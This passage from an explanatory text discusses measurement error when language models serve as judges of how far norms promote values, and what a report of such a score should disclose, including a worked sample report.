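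*Rating the Raters* (2026) applied this kind of measurement to hate speech in online comments. Scores based only on people and scores based only on language models ranked the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe. If a designer upgrades the judge halfway through a project, every norm's score could therefore shift, even if the new judge still ranks the norms correctly.

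Comparing numbers across values is harder still. Suppose a norm promotes each of two values, care for nature and humility, in 30% of transitions, and the judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.80 for care for nature and 0.30 for humility, the observed shares are 0.275 and 0.125. The norm would seem to promote care for nature more than twice as often as humility.

Even a perfect judge couldn't establish that one step of fairness is worth as much as one step of security. Sierra and colleagues accept that their approach eventually requires a common scale for values, but they don't say how to combine them. Without a common scale, a designer can still rank the norms separately for each value. A norm that ranks first for every value is best under any positive weights. If no norm does, somebody has to decide how much each value matters.

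### What to report with the number

A degree of alignment of +0.08 means little without the definition and procedure behind it. A report of such a figure should define the value as the prompt does, and give the exact model, its settings, the prompt version and the date. It should also explain how labels were converted to numbers and whether the formula used transitions, differences between states or final states, because a bias affects each of these differently.

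Readers also need to know how well people agree with each other when they judge the same kind of item for the same value. In *Rating the Raters*, people answered several questions about the same comments, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.54 for a question about status to 0.81 for one about respect.

The interval should cover uncertainty in both the correction and the sampled paths, and the report should list what the interval leaves out, such as changes of prompt or model. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and for comparisons also the difference in J with its own interval. When these figures look bad, he advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the best result. For scores combined across occupations, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) also recommends reporting the signed average error and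 the full distribution of scores, which would reveal gains and losses that cancel in the average.

For the corrected example above, a report might read:

> Fairness means that the volunteers share the work evenly, measured in hours. The task-sharing rule's degree of alignment with fairness is +0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to +0.09), averaged over 10,000 simulated paths of ten transitions. The judge's average was +0.08, but we subtracted 0.05 because the judge scored 200 transitions, one from each of 200 random paths, that much higher than the volunteers did. The judge was a saved copy of an open model at temperature 0, with version 3 of our prompt. It scored each transition from −2 to +2, and we divided the scores by 2 and counted "not at stake" as 0. Two volunteers scored the 200 transitions independently, with a weighted kappa of 0.61. For 4% of the scores they agreed on, the judge's score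 had the opposite sign. The interval doesn't cover changes to the prompt, the model or the simulation.

The interval includes zero, so this designer can't yet claim that the rule promotes fairness. The uncorrected +0.08 would have suggested that it does.
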